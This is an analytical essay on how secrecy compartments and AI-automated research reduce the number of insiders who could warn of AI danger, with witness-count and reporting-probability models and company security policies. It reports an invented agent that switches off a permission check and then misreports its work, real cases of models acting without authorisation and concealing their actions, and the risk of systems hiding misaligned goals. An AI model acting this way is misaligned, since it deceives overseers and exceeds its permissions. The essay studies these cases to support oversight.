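# How Compartmentalization and AI-Automated Research Reduce the Number of People Who Could Warn of AI Danger

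## Why a warning from inside needs a person who saw the evidence

An insider warning about artificial intelligence is a report, from someone who works in or with an AI developer, that one of its systems could cause severe harm. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and their staff may be the only people who use those systems for months at a time. Evidence of danger from that period is in the companies' records and in the memory of whoever looked at them. Nobody can warn of the danger unless someone has looked at that evidence and understood it.

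People in the field call these companies frontier AI developers, or frontier labs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) used the term for five of them: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced capabilities of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar products.

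### What happens before release

After training and testing a model, a developer commonly uses it inside the company before customers get it. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues use a slightly narrower definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers only systems that no one outside the developer can use. They found that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and that it finished Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models may stay inside the company for their whole lifetime.

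METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for watching the period before release closely. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. With most products, the people at risk are the buyers, so a test before sale makes sense, as with crash tests for cars. But a powerful model can do harm before anyone buys it, because thieves can steal it and employees can misuse it. It could also sabotage research or copy itself off the company's computers while running as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools. Some of this could happen during training. A danger sign here means an observation inside an AI project that suggests a risk of severe harm, such as a dangerous capability, deception by a model or an unauthorized action.

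Some danger signs never appear outside the company. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. An internal system may also have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of its successors, none of which a customer could give it. Stix and colleagues expected companies to discover many safety problems by running into them at work. They reasoned mostly from incentives because so little about internal use was public, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) has since described a case that fits. A model that works unattended for long stretches misbehaved during limited use by staff, in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access under closer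 monitoring. A customer who used the model after those changes would be less likely to see the original behaviour.

In the summer of 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models that played a key part in the attack was an unreleased model that OpenAI has never publicly named and has since deactivated. Outside OpenAI, only the people whose systems it attacked saw how it behaved.

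Outsiders can see some of the evidence themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. An embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside a developer with access to its systems and records, could see more than a visiting tester, but both depend on the developer to let them in.

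### From sign to warning

Suppose a developer tests a new agent overnight by asking it to fix a faulty program. A permission check blocks the repair, so the agent turns the check off, fixes the program, turns the check back on and writes in its final summary that it changed only the program. By morning the test counts as a pass. Five things have to happen for the outside world to learn that this model hides what it does.

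1. The developer records the sign. It has to keep the agent's transcript, the stored record of what the agent did and, where the developer keeps that too, of its written reasoning. Storing only the closing summary would preserve the false statement and lose the evidence against it.
2. A person sees it. Few people have a reason to open the log of a test that went well. An AI monitor, an automated system that checks other AI systems' activity and alerts people, might flag the entry, but someone still has to read the alert.
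3. That person recognizes it. An engineer could take the disabled check for routine housekeeping. To find the deception she has to know what the check was for, and she has to compare the log with the summary.
4. She can report it with evidence. She needs somewhere to take it and a way to pass on the log itself, because managers and officials can easily wave away a bare claim that the model lied.
5. Someone outside the project receives it, such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist.

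A human witness is a person who has seen a danger sign, can recognize it as one and is able to report it. A witness may still not report, and the reporting probability is the chance that a given human witness tells someone outside the project what they saw. The first four steps happen inside the developer and are the subject here. What a regulator or a newspaper does with a warning depends on those institutions.

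Even a well-run hotline doesn't help if nobody opened the log containing the evidence, because strength at one step does not make up for failure at another. People may also see the evidence only some time after it is recorded. In the Hugging Face case, Axios reported that researchers found out only later that the agents had built their own message board.

Something close to the invented case has happened. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* credits the company's own researchers with spotting the behaviour, and OpenAI's head of safety systems then explained the problem to the *Wall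 Street Journal*. All five steps worked, and the company itself did the reporting. So a developer can find such a sign and publish it when it wants to. The episode is much weaker evidence about signs that a developer would prefer to keep quiet, which are the ones where an independent-minded witness matters most.

### Compartments and automated research

A compartment is a set of information open only to a named list of people, and reading someone in means formally adding them to that list. Under a need-to-know rule, people get access only if their own task requires it. Companies have good reasons to restrict information this way, especially the risk of theft, and people who worry about hidden dangers ask for such limits too. METR wants developers to secure a model's weights, the numbers a thief could copy to run the model, before they build anything stronger. Stix and colleagues recommend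 tiers of access based on necessity and possibly on security clearance.

In the invented case, a compartment keeps most of the staff from seeing the log. Need-to-know rules can also keep the tester who has the log from recognizing what it shows, if she cannot see the document that explains what the permission check protects. They make reporting harder too, because she cannot show the log to a colleague who is not on the access list and ask what he thinks. Where a government classifies the work, staff need both a security clearance and a need to know before they can see a particular secret.

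In AI-automated research, AI systems do AI development work, such as coding, experiments and analysis, while people direct or check some of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cites statements by two chief executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described his company's model Claude as having a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

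Automation mainly threatens people's ability to see the evidence and recognize what it means. It need not harm record-keeping and may even help, since agents can leave fuller logs than people do. But where an employee once ran and watched an experiment, there is now a transcript that nobody may read. Stix and colleagues described human review of AI-written code as current best practice and warned that AI could produce code faster than people can review it. Later, staff may also become unable to recognize the evidence, as the work moves beyond what they can follow. One researcher told Field and colleagues that a major milestone would come "if we can't understand how the model works at all". Another, a professor, expected that once AI systems could run whole research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them.

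### Kokotajlo's argument about secret training

In an April 2025 post, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave an early full statement of the worry that secrecy and automation together could leave very few people in a position to object (Kokotajlo, 2025). The post appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he founded. He defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thought there was a good chance that someone would train one before the end of the decade.

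He predicted that, by default, AGI would stay a closely guarded secret for some months. Only a few teams inside an internal silo, plus the leadership and security staff, would know what the latest systems could do. He guessed that developers at the time typically announced a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. He offered no data for the guess. GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI fall within his range, but that is one case, and it measures the time to release, which can come well after an announcement.

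Kokotajlo also expected AGI to do much of the research, so the project would need fewer people than other recent secret projects. His examples were Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, and Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google worked on to analyse drone footage. A few dozen people would investigate whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials from the US executive branch would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. He thought company leaders would want the president on their side early, because a president who already shared the secret would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. There would still be few outside experts, because any of them could leak.

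He thought having so few people was dangerous because some AI systems with unintended goals would try to stop anyone from noticing, as the agent in the invented case does in a small way. Others would behave badly in plain sight, and people could correct them. He thought that with so few people checking, and in a hurry, the most likely result was a system far beyond human ability that had the wrong goals while the people in charge believed it had the right ones.

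He said he was not confident in these predictions. He allowed that secrecy might be impossible if, for instance, training required a system to learn from millions of conversations with customers. His estimate of a few dozen people is the figure that matters most for warnings, and he based it on how he pictured such a project running, not on a staff count.

He had once held nearly the opposite view of openness, thinking that announcing milestones would drive rivals to race harder and that someone who cut corners on safety or grabbed power would win. By 2025 he believed that the rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He wrote that the Chinese government would find out regardless of what the American public knew, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while it was kept secret from Congress. He also thought he had underrated the danger of power in very few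 hands. He now favoured a compromise in which the public knows what the systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists cannot get the weights, and he included proposals for disclosure.

### The presumption that secrets get out

Most people at first think such a scenario could not stay secret, and they have reasons to think so. The large developers employ thousands of people, staff move between rival companies, and insiders talk to journalists. Both of Kokotajlo's own examples, Dragonfly and Google's part in Maven, became public in 2018 while Google was still working on them.

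AI researchers disagree about whether companies will keep their most capable systems from the public. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Half of these expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competitive advantage and scarce computing power. Ten interviewees gave financial reasons to expect release. One, a startup founder, thought people overestimate the odds of secrecy because labs have to keep raising billions and showing investors growing revenue. Others mentioned leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting, and three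 doubted that any company could keep its lead, because of staff mobility, espionage and parallel discovery. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the sample was not random, so the interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers accept each one.

The arguments that AI companies leak are good, but nearly all of them concern capabilities. Investors want to hear what a model can do, and engineers who change jobs take their know-how with them, but neither group has much reason to pass on the log of a test that went badly. OpenAI, for example, published its account of its long-running model's misbehaviour about two months after announcing that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. A rumour that a powerful system exists may well get out of a company of thousands, but a regulator could still lack the evidence that the fourth step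 requires.

For the same reason, the number of employees is a poor guide to the number of possible witnesses, who must have been able to open the log and understand it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should disclose roughly how many employees have access to internally deployed models, and how senior they are. California's SB 53 already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but as the paper interprets the law, it does not specify what they must disclose about the deployments themselves. Developers publish no access lists, so outsiders cannot yet check Kokotajlo's figure of a few dozen against a real project.

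## How to count potential witnesses and estimate the chance of a warning

An auditor has to count witnesses separately for each danger sign. The people who could report that a model deceives its testers are often not the people who could report that it can help design a pathogen, so a single figure for a whole company means little. For the agent that switched off a permission check, the auditor might define the sign as the transcript of that overnight test. The auditor also has to set a closing date, such as the end of the quarter, because someone who first opens the transcript a year later cannot give an early warning.

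### From headcount to witnesses

Suppose the auditor can see all the developer's records. None of the figures below come from a real company.

1. Start with everyone who works for the developer, including contractors and outside testers. That is 3,000 people.
2. Keep those who had permission to open the transcript. The permission list as it stood that quarter, which may differ from today's, has 300 names on it.
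3. Keep those who looked. Access logs show that 60 people opened the transcript or an alert that quoted the passage.
4. Keep those who could recognize the sign. Thirty of the 60 knew what the check protected and could tell that the summary was false. The auditor can interview them or, more reliably, give them a similar transcript with a known problem in it and see who notices.
5. Keep those who could report it with evidence. Most of the 30 saw the passage on a dashboard that no longer shows it, and they kept no note of where the log is. Five can still open the transcript or give its reference number, and they know of someone outside the company who may lawfully receive it.

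That leaves five human witnesses in a company of 3,000. At a real developer, some of these steps might rule out far fewer people, and an auditor would want to know which steps.

The numbers from the first two steps are the easiest to get, but they are not enough to count potential witnesses. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the entire staff of the US National Security Agency, 30,000 people, as the number who knew about PRISM, its programme for collecting internet users' data. He chose this figure to be cautious for his own purpose, and wrote that the true number was probably a lot lower. An auditor who did the same would count witnesses who do not exist and so overestimate the chance of a warning. The access figures that Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose would not be enough either, since an employee may use a model every day without being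 able to read the logs of its tests.

Access logs can mislead too, because a person may open a transcript of several thousand lines and read only the last ten, or an AI agent may open it under an employee's account. Multiplying percentages can also give the wrong count. If a fifth of the 300 people with access looked, and a tenth could have recognized the sign, multiplying gives six people who looked and could have recognized it. But the specialists who understand such transcripts are also the ones who open them. In this example all 30 of them looked, so the correct count is 30. It is safer to work with lists of names and cross people off.

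People who have left the company are easy to miss when counting witnesses. They still remember what they saw, although they may no longer be able to point to the record. Someone who heard about the log from a colleague has not seen it and can only pass on a rumour. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, notes that a secret told to a friend or relative may go no further, and that even if it spreads, outsiders cannot easily judge how much weight to give it. If each compartment holds only part of the evidence, the count may also be zero even though dozens of people saw something.

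### The chance that at least one person reports

Let n be the number of witnesses and p the reporting probability over a stated period, here one year. The chance that a given witness stays silent is 1 − p. If the witnesses decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a report is about 95% with 300 witnesses, 26% with 30, and 5% with five. Those witness counts come from the second, fourth and fifth steps of the count. An auditor who treated everyone on the access list as a witness would therefore put the chance of a warning at 95% when it was 5%. Kokotajlo's guess of a few dozen people in the know would put a project near 26%, but only if all of them could recognize the sign and report it.

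The first cuts to a large group lower the chance of a warning only slightly. If each witness has a 1% chance of reporting (p = 0.01), going from 3,000 witnesses to 300 lowers the chance of a report from near certainty to 95%, and a company that tried this might conclude that restricting access was safe. Once the number of witnesses, n, is well below 1/p, which is 100 people here, the chance of a report is close to n times p, so halving the group nearly halves the chance of a warning.

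The same formula also shows how willing the remaining people would have to be to warn. To keep the chance of a warning at 95%, p must equal 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 9.5% for 30 witnesses and 45% for five. When p is small, a 95% chance requires about 3/p witnesses.

The value of p varies from person to person, and it is close to zero for a director who has decided to keep the sign quiet. When the values differ, the chance that nobody reports is the product of each person's chance of staying silent. Suppose four of the five witnesses each have a p of 1% and the fifth, who has complained before, has a p of 20%. The chance of a report is then about 23%. If the company moves the fifth person to another project, the chance falls to about 4%, even though four witnesses remain. Where the group is already small, an auditor should ask who left as well as how many.

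The calculation assumes that people have already seen the sign. It does not include the probability that a transcript someone selects for checking shows the sign.

### When witnesses are alike, in a hurry or easy to identify

The formula assumes that people decide independently, that they have a full year, and that one report is enough. The table keeps the average reporting probability at 1% a year and changes one of these assumptions at a time.

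| Assumption | 300 witnesses | 30 witnesses | 5 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, one year, one report | 95% | 26% | 5% |
| An even chance that nobody in the group is willing to report | 50% | 23% | 5% |
| Three months instead of a year | 53% | 7% | 1% |
| Two reports needed | 80% | 4% | 0.1% |

Witnesses on one project often have the same boss, similar contracts and similar beliefs about how risky the work is. The second row therefore assumes an even chance that the whole group accepts the company's explanation and nobody reports. Otherwise, each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The 300 witnesses now produce a warning only half the time, because adding more people doesn't help if the whole group accepts the explanation. The chance of a warning from five witnesses falls little in percentage points, because it was already low. The drop from 300 witnesses to 30 also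 becomes smaller in percentage points.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. In at least 40% of the cases, the person had doubted that anyone would act on the report, and in at least 47%, social pressure had discouraged them from speaking. Such doubts and pressure usually affect a whole team, so they can keep colleagues silent together. When one person does speak, colleagues who had been waiting may also come forward to back her up.

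Time matters because internal use before a release may last only a few months. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, notes that many secrets have to last only until they have served their purpose. If p is 1% over a year and people are equally likely to speak in any month, p over three months is about 0.25%. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. But half of those first reports went to someone inside the organization, while at least 83% of the final ones went outside. A witness who tries her manager first, as most employers would want, may reach a regulator too late for a warning to help.

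The last row covers the case where a regulator will not act until a second person confirms the first one's account. In that case, 30 witnesses give about a 4% chance of a usable warning. A witness who can hand over the log depends less on a second person's confirmation, which is another reason to count only people who could report with evidence.

The table does not account for leakers being easier to identify in small groups. A leaked log that 300 people have read points to nobody in particular, but if only five have read it, the company can interview them all in a morning and compare the press reports with what each of them opened. Fear of being identified could lower p as n falls. If p drops from 1% to 0.25% when the group shrinks from 300 people to 30, the chance of a report over a full year is about 7%, compared with 26% if p stays at 1%. With only three months to report in, it would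 be about 2%.

Beri and Baker found retaliation in between 57% and 67% of their cases, most often harassment or dismissal, so the fear is reasonable. Four people in the sample sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. The other 26 apparently did not seek it, and someone who intends to speak publicly loses little by being easy to identify. The sample probably understates how much anonymity matters, because famous whistleblowers are mostly people whose names the public knows. It also contains only people who reported successfully, so it can show what they went through but cannot give a value for p. That would require knowing how many others saw the same things and said nothing.

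### Grimes's estimate of how long secrets last

In his 2016 paper, published in the journal *PLoS ONE*, Grimes tried to put a number on something close to p. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. He supposed that N people hold a secret and that each has a chance p per year of exposing it, whether on purpose or by accident. The probability L that the secret has come out after t years is then

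L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The witness-count formula gives φ, the chance that at least one of the N people exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes then treated exposure as a Poisson process, in which leaks happen at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. Under this assumption, the chance that no leak has happened by time t is e^(−tφ).

He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the FBI's long use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after it had become the cure. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out, and solved for the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

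| Case | Exposed by | People, as Grimes counted them | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Edward Snowden, a contractor | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | Peter Buxtun, a health service employee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, a Moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of coming out within four years. The same model gives small groups a much lower chance of exposure. Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure. If 300 people at an AI developer had seen a danger sign, the chance that one of them exposed it within a year would be about 0.1% at his lowest rate and about 7% at his highest.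 Ross says in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind against conspiracy theories do not rule out a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else. A critique on the website Little Atoms points out that Grimes's sample includes no groups of 10 or 20 people.

His rates are probably too low for true witnesses, though, because he divided by total headcount. Only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the FBI scandal. Using 28 in his formula instead of 500 raises the leak rate from 0.02% to about 0.4% a year, and the chance that at least one of 300 witnesses speaks within the year from 7% to about 73%. The right count isn't 28 either, because Whitehurst exposed problems across the whole laboratory. But one decision about whom to count changes the leak rate eighteenfold, so the estimates deserve little weight. Hagen adds that staff size has little to do with how many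 people are in a position to find out. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, while the NSA kept PRISM secret from most of its employees.

Hagen's main objection is that Grimes could learn only from secrets that came out. Nobody can list the secrets people are still keeping, so nobody knows whether the three cases are typical or leaked unusually easily. Grimes acknowledged that this might make his p too high. He thought his cautious choices elsewhere more than made up for it, and noted that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out fast. He may be right, but Hagen's objection also applies to Watergate, since it came out too.

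The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites, objects that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators, so their cases do not measure how often conspirators talk. Hagen accepts the facts but replies that all three worked within the institutions concerned. Their cases are useful for counting witnesses because an auditor hopes to find people who come across the evidence but had no part in the decision to hide it. Such people may spend years on internal channels, as Whitehurst did when he wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997.

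Three days after Grimes's paper was published, nmrqip (2016) pointed out a mathematical error in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. The paper's first equation holds only if φ stays constant, but Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die or leave. Some of his curves therefore bent downwards, as if a secret that was already out could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk as the group changes. This did not change his results for groups of constant size, on which his main conclusions rested. Another commenter objected that one of the three leak rates was over 50 times the other two, too wide a spread to support any general value, and the journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

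The correction matters for AI projects because compartments tighten and staff move. A simple way to apply it is to add up witness-years. If 300 people can report a sign during the first month and only 30 can during the remaining eleven, the total is 52.5 witness-years. If each witness has a 1% chance per year of giving a warning, the chance of at least one warning is about 41%, compared with 95% if all 300 could report all year.

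In this formula φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so even a million people would have at most a 63% chance of exposing a secret in the first year. For groups this large, the answer also depends on the time unit. Using years, Grimes found that a cancer cure hidden by 714,000 drug company employees would have a 95% chance of coming out after about three years. When Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the same leak rate in weeks, a plot by 887,000 drug company employees reached that chance after 45 weeks. The simpler expression 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) avoids the problem and gives nearly the same answer for a few hundred people.

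### Whether smaller groups speak up more readily

People may be more willing to speak when fewer others could do it for them. If that effect is large enough, cutting the number of witnesses does not lower the chance of a warning. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this idea as a game and connects it with "diffusion of responsibility", psychologists' term for each bystander to an emergency leaving it to the others to help.

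In the game, each of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses a smaller amount, c. Each person would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like someone else to do it. If they cannot agree on who should act, the game has a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability and nobody can do better by changing only their own.

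The probability follows in a few lines. Let q be the chance that a given person stays silent. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b unless all the other n − 1 people stay silent too, so she can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)). She is willing to leave the matter to chance only if the two amounts are equal, which makes q^(n−1) equal to c/b. Hence q is the (n − 1)th root of c/b, the form in which Diekmann (1993) states the result, and the chance that nobody acts is

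q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the harm to a person who acts is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2), the chance that everyone stays silent is 4% for two people, 13% for five and 19% for 30, and it approaches 20% for very large groups. Shrinking the group from 300 to 30 therefore raises the chance of a report slightly, from 80% to 81%. Each person's chance of acting rises from about 0.5% to about 5%, which offsets the tenfold drop in numbers.

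The invented figures in the first row of the table hold p at 1% for every group size, whereas in this model p depends on the size of the group.

Other theorists have tested whether the result holds under different assumptions. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that the chance of nobody acting still rises with group size when several people may offer but only one of them has to carry out the task. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumed that people dislike uncertain odds and got a different result. In her version, the chance that someone acts may fall as a small group grows, but it reaches certainty in larger groups because some people always volunteer and others never do. This is closer to how most people would picture a whistleblower, and it restores the case for large numbers, since a bigger group is more likely to include someone who always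 acts. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, considered players who can see what the others do. They choose how long to wait in the hope that someone else goes first, and waiting is harmful when a model is in use for only a few months.

Experiments support half of Diekmann's prediction. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), drawing on studies published in 2017 and 2021, reports that individuals in larger groups are less likely to act, but that researchers typically do not find that larger groups as a whole are less likely to produce a volunteer. The first finding means that p should rise somewhat as a group shrinks, so holding it fixed exaggerates the loss. The second gives no reason to expect more warnings from smaller groups, which may produce about as many or fewer. Volunteers in these experiments also did not risk their careers, as someone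 giving a real warning might.

Several of the game's assumptions also fit an AI developer badly. It holds c/b constant, but a source in a smaller group is easier to identify, which raises c. If c/b is 0.2 for 300 people but 0.5 for five, the chance that all stay silent rises from 20% to 42%. The game also assumes that every player knows the emergency is real and how many others have seen it. A member of a compartment may know neither, and may suppose that a safety team she has never met is dealing with the problem. Finally, the game assumes that the benefit is the same however many people act. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) makes that assumption for passers-by who might rescue an injured person, where it is reasonable. But a second witness to a hidden log can add to the benefit by corroborating the first and making the warning more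 credible.

Fewer witnesses would not always mean fewer warnings. If a company cuts its access list from 300 names to 60 and the 240 it removes had never opened the log, the final count stays at five. If everyone on a project shares the same mistaken confidence in it, nobody will give a warning, whether the project has 30 people or 300. And if the remaining people become more likely to report about as fast as their number falls, the two changes cancel out, as they do in Diekmann's game. A sense of responsibility or a job description might make them more likely to report. In the formula, one outside examiner with a duty to report such signs and a 95% chance of doing so gives about the same chance of a warning as 300 employees at 1% each, as long as the company lets her see the logs.

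## How to find out who is inside a company's compartments

An auditor who wants to count the witnesses at a company must first find out who is inside each compartment. The company may list the names in one document, or the auditor may have to gather them from permissions in code repositories, chat channels and test dashboards. The auditor should also ask who chose the people in each compartment, because that person largely decided who could become a witness.

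### How a compartment works

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, describe what compartments would look like at an AI company. They wrote the report for RAND, a US research organization that works on public policy. Its subject is the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, and it defines five levels of protection. Level 1 should stop amateurs, while level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Compartments become formal at level 3, where a company would have:

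- a list of named people for each compartment, and a documented process for approving every change to it
- a codeword for the compartment, and a confidentiality agreement that forbids members to pass information to other compartments
- training on what members may say to people outside
- permissions for code and data that follow the list automatically, so that someone who comes off it loses access everywhere
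- logs of attempts to reach or move information across the boundary, with alerts for unusual ones.

The paper follows one request through every level. An invented researcher, Dr. Chen, chooses training data and wants to know how another team's training recipe depends on that data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see. At level 1, she logs in and reads it in the other team's files. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, the compartment's owner must authorize the transfer, and a member writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a marker that identifies her as the recipient. At level 5, she does not know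 who works in the other compartment, and nobody can belong to both.

From level 2 upwards, Dr. Chen sees only what someone on the other team chose to put in the summary. If the recipe might teach a model to deceive its testers, she would find out only if whoever wrote the summary had noticed the risk and thought she needed to know. The marker at level 4 also makes a leak easy to trace, which may make witnesses less willing to report.

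Formal compartments (level 3) can be easier for an auditor to examine than informal need-to-know rules (level 2), because they leave records such as names, approvals and logs. Informal rules depend on managers' judgement, so the company may have no list of who has access, and the auditor then has to reconstruct one from permissions and interviews.

The levels describe what is needed to resist a given attacker, not what any particular developer does. The paper draws mostly on security specialists, and only one of the 20 people in its workshop had expertise in AI safety. Level 2 and above include a way for staff to report security concerns without reprisal. An auditor should check whether a company's channel also accepts reports about how a model behaves.

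### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published its rules for secret projects. It wanted to contain "infohazards", by which it meant information that would help anyone build AGI sooner, such as code that trains models faster. The rules did not cover information that would merely damage the company's reputation.

Staff had to mark every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, while looser groups could know about a private one. Every secret project had an access document listing everyone who knew about it, including people outside the company. If a project became secret later, people who had known about it but no longer worked on it went on a separate list. An auditor would need that list to count former members.

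One senior leader, the "infohazard coordinator", had access to every secret. To admit a new person, a member raised the name with the project leader and then told the other members, who could object. The coordinator settled any objection and could veto a newcomer even if everyone else agreed. Anyone could ask to make a project secret, and the coordinator had to accept unless he could show a reason not to. Making a private project public was much harder. All its members had to agree, and they had to get approval from a strong majority of the trusted outsiders they consulted.

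Members could tell colleagues only that they worked on secret projects. Ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn how many such projects existed. Members kept the files in a folder that only people on the list could open, and by default they shared information by word of mouth rather than in writing.

Conjecture asked staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and anyone who deliberately broke the rules, including senior leaders, would lose their job. The coordinator decided whether a breach was deliberate, unless he was the suspect. The company also promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith, except in cases of egregious leaks.

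Suppose the transcript of the agent that switched off its permission check belonged to one of these projects. Knowing about the deception would not help anyone build AGI, but members had to treat all information about a secret project as secret unless they had agreed in writing to exempt it. A researcher who wanted a colleague's opinion would first have to get the colleague admitted to the project, and the coordinator could refuse. A single member could block publication. If the team had discussed the transcript only aloud, there would be no record that anyone had recognized the problem.

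Conjecture justified its secrecy with the same arithmetic that gives the chance of a warning. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. The company also listed "particularly scary projects", the ones where an outsider would most want a warning, among the circumstances that make a leak more likely.

The policy suited a small company and was meant to prevent careless talk, not to stop spies. Staff may also have followed its rules loosely.

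### Information tenting at OpenAI

A much larger developer appears to have used similar rules. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes the report to several unnamed people close to the company, who said that OpenAI limited information about a project to the team members it had read in and walled off code, data and even conversations between teams.

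The main example was o1, a step-by-step reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024. Dataconomy (2025) reports that only team members admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* and TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* give much the same account. All four articles rely on the *Financial Times* report, so they count as one source. OpenAI did not answer TechRadar's questions, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI described the measures as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a specific incident.

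One of the newspaper's sources said at first "you either had everything or nothing". Later, the source said, OpenAI gave more people access to the things they needed while keeping them out of others. This could increase the number of people with some access but reduce the number who can see a whole project. An auditor who only counted the people with access would think oversight had improved.

None of the four articles gives the number of people inside the o1 tent or the date when OpenAI read in its safety staff. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on o1 that outside testers had access to several versions of the model between early August and mid-September 2024. For part of that time, an outside tester may have known more about how o1 behaved than an OpenAI engineer who sat near the o1 team.

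The newspaper's account covers only OpenAI. An examiner at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Safe Superintelligence (a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist) would therefore have to use that company's own records to establish whether it has compartments and who is inside them.

### What the secrecy protects

Companies have strong reasons for such rules. RAND (2024) studied the theft of model weights, which had reportedly cost $78 million to train for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could run such a model without restrictions or monitoring for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. RAND advised companies to reduce the number of people authorized to access model weights, a step they could take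 right away.

Techniques are harder to protect than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few servers, but an engineer can explain a technique in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. So a stolen technique can save a rival a lot of money. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who take bribes, spies who get themselves hired and researchers who talk too freely at conferences. Compartments limit how much any one of these people can give away.

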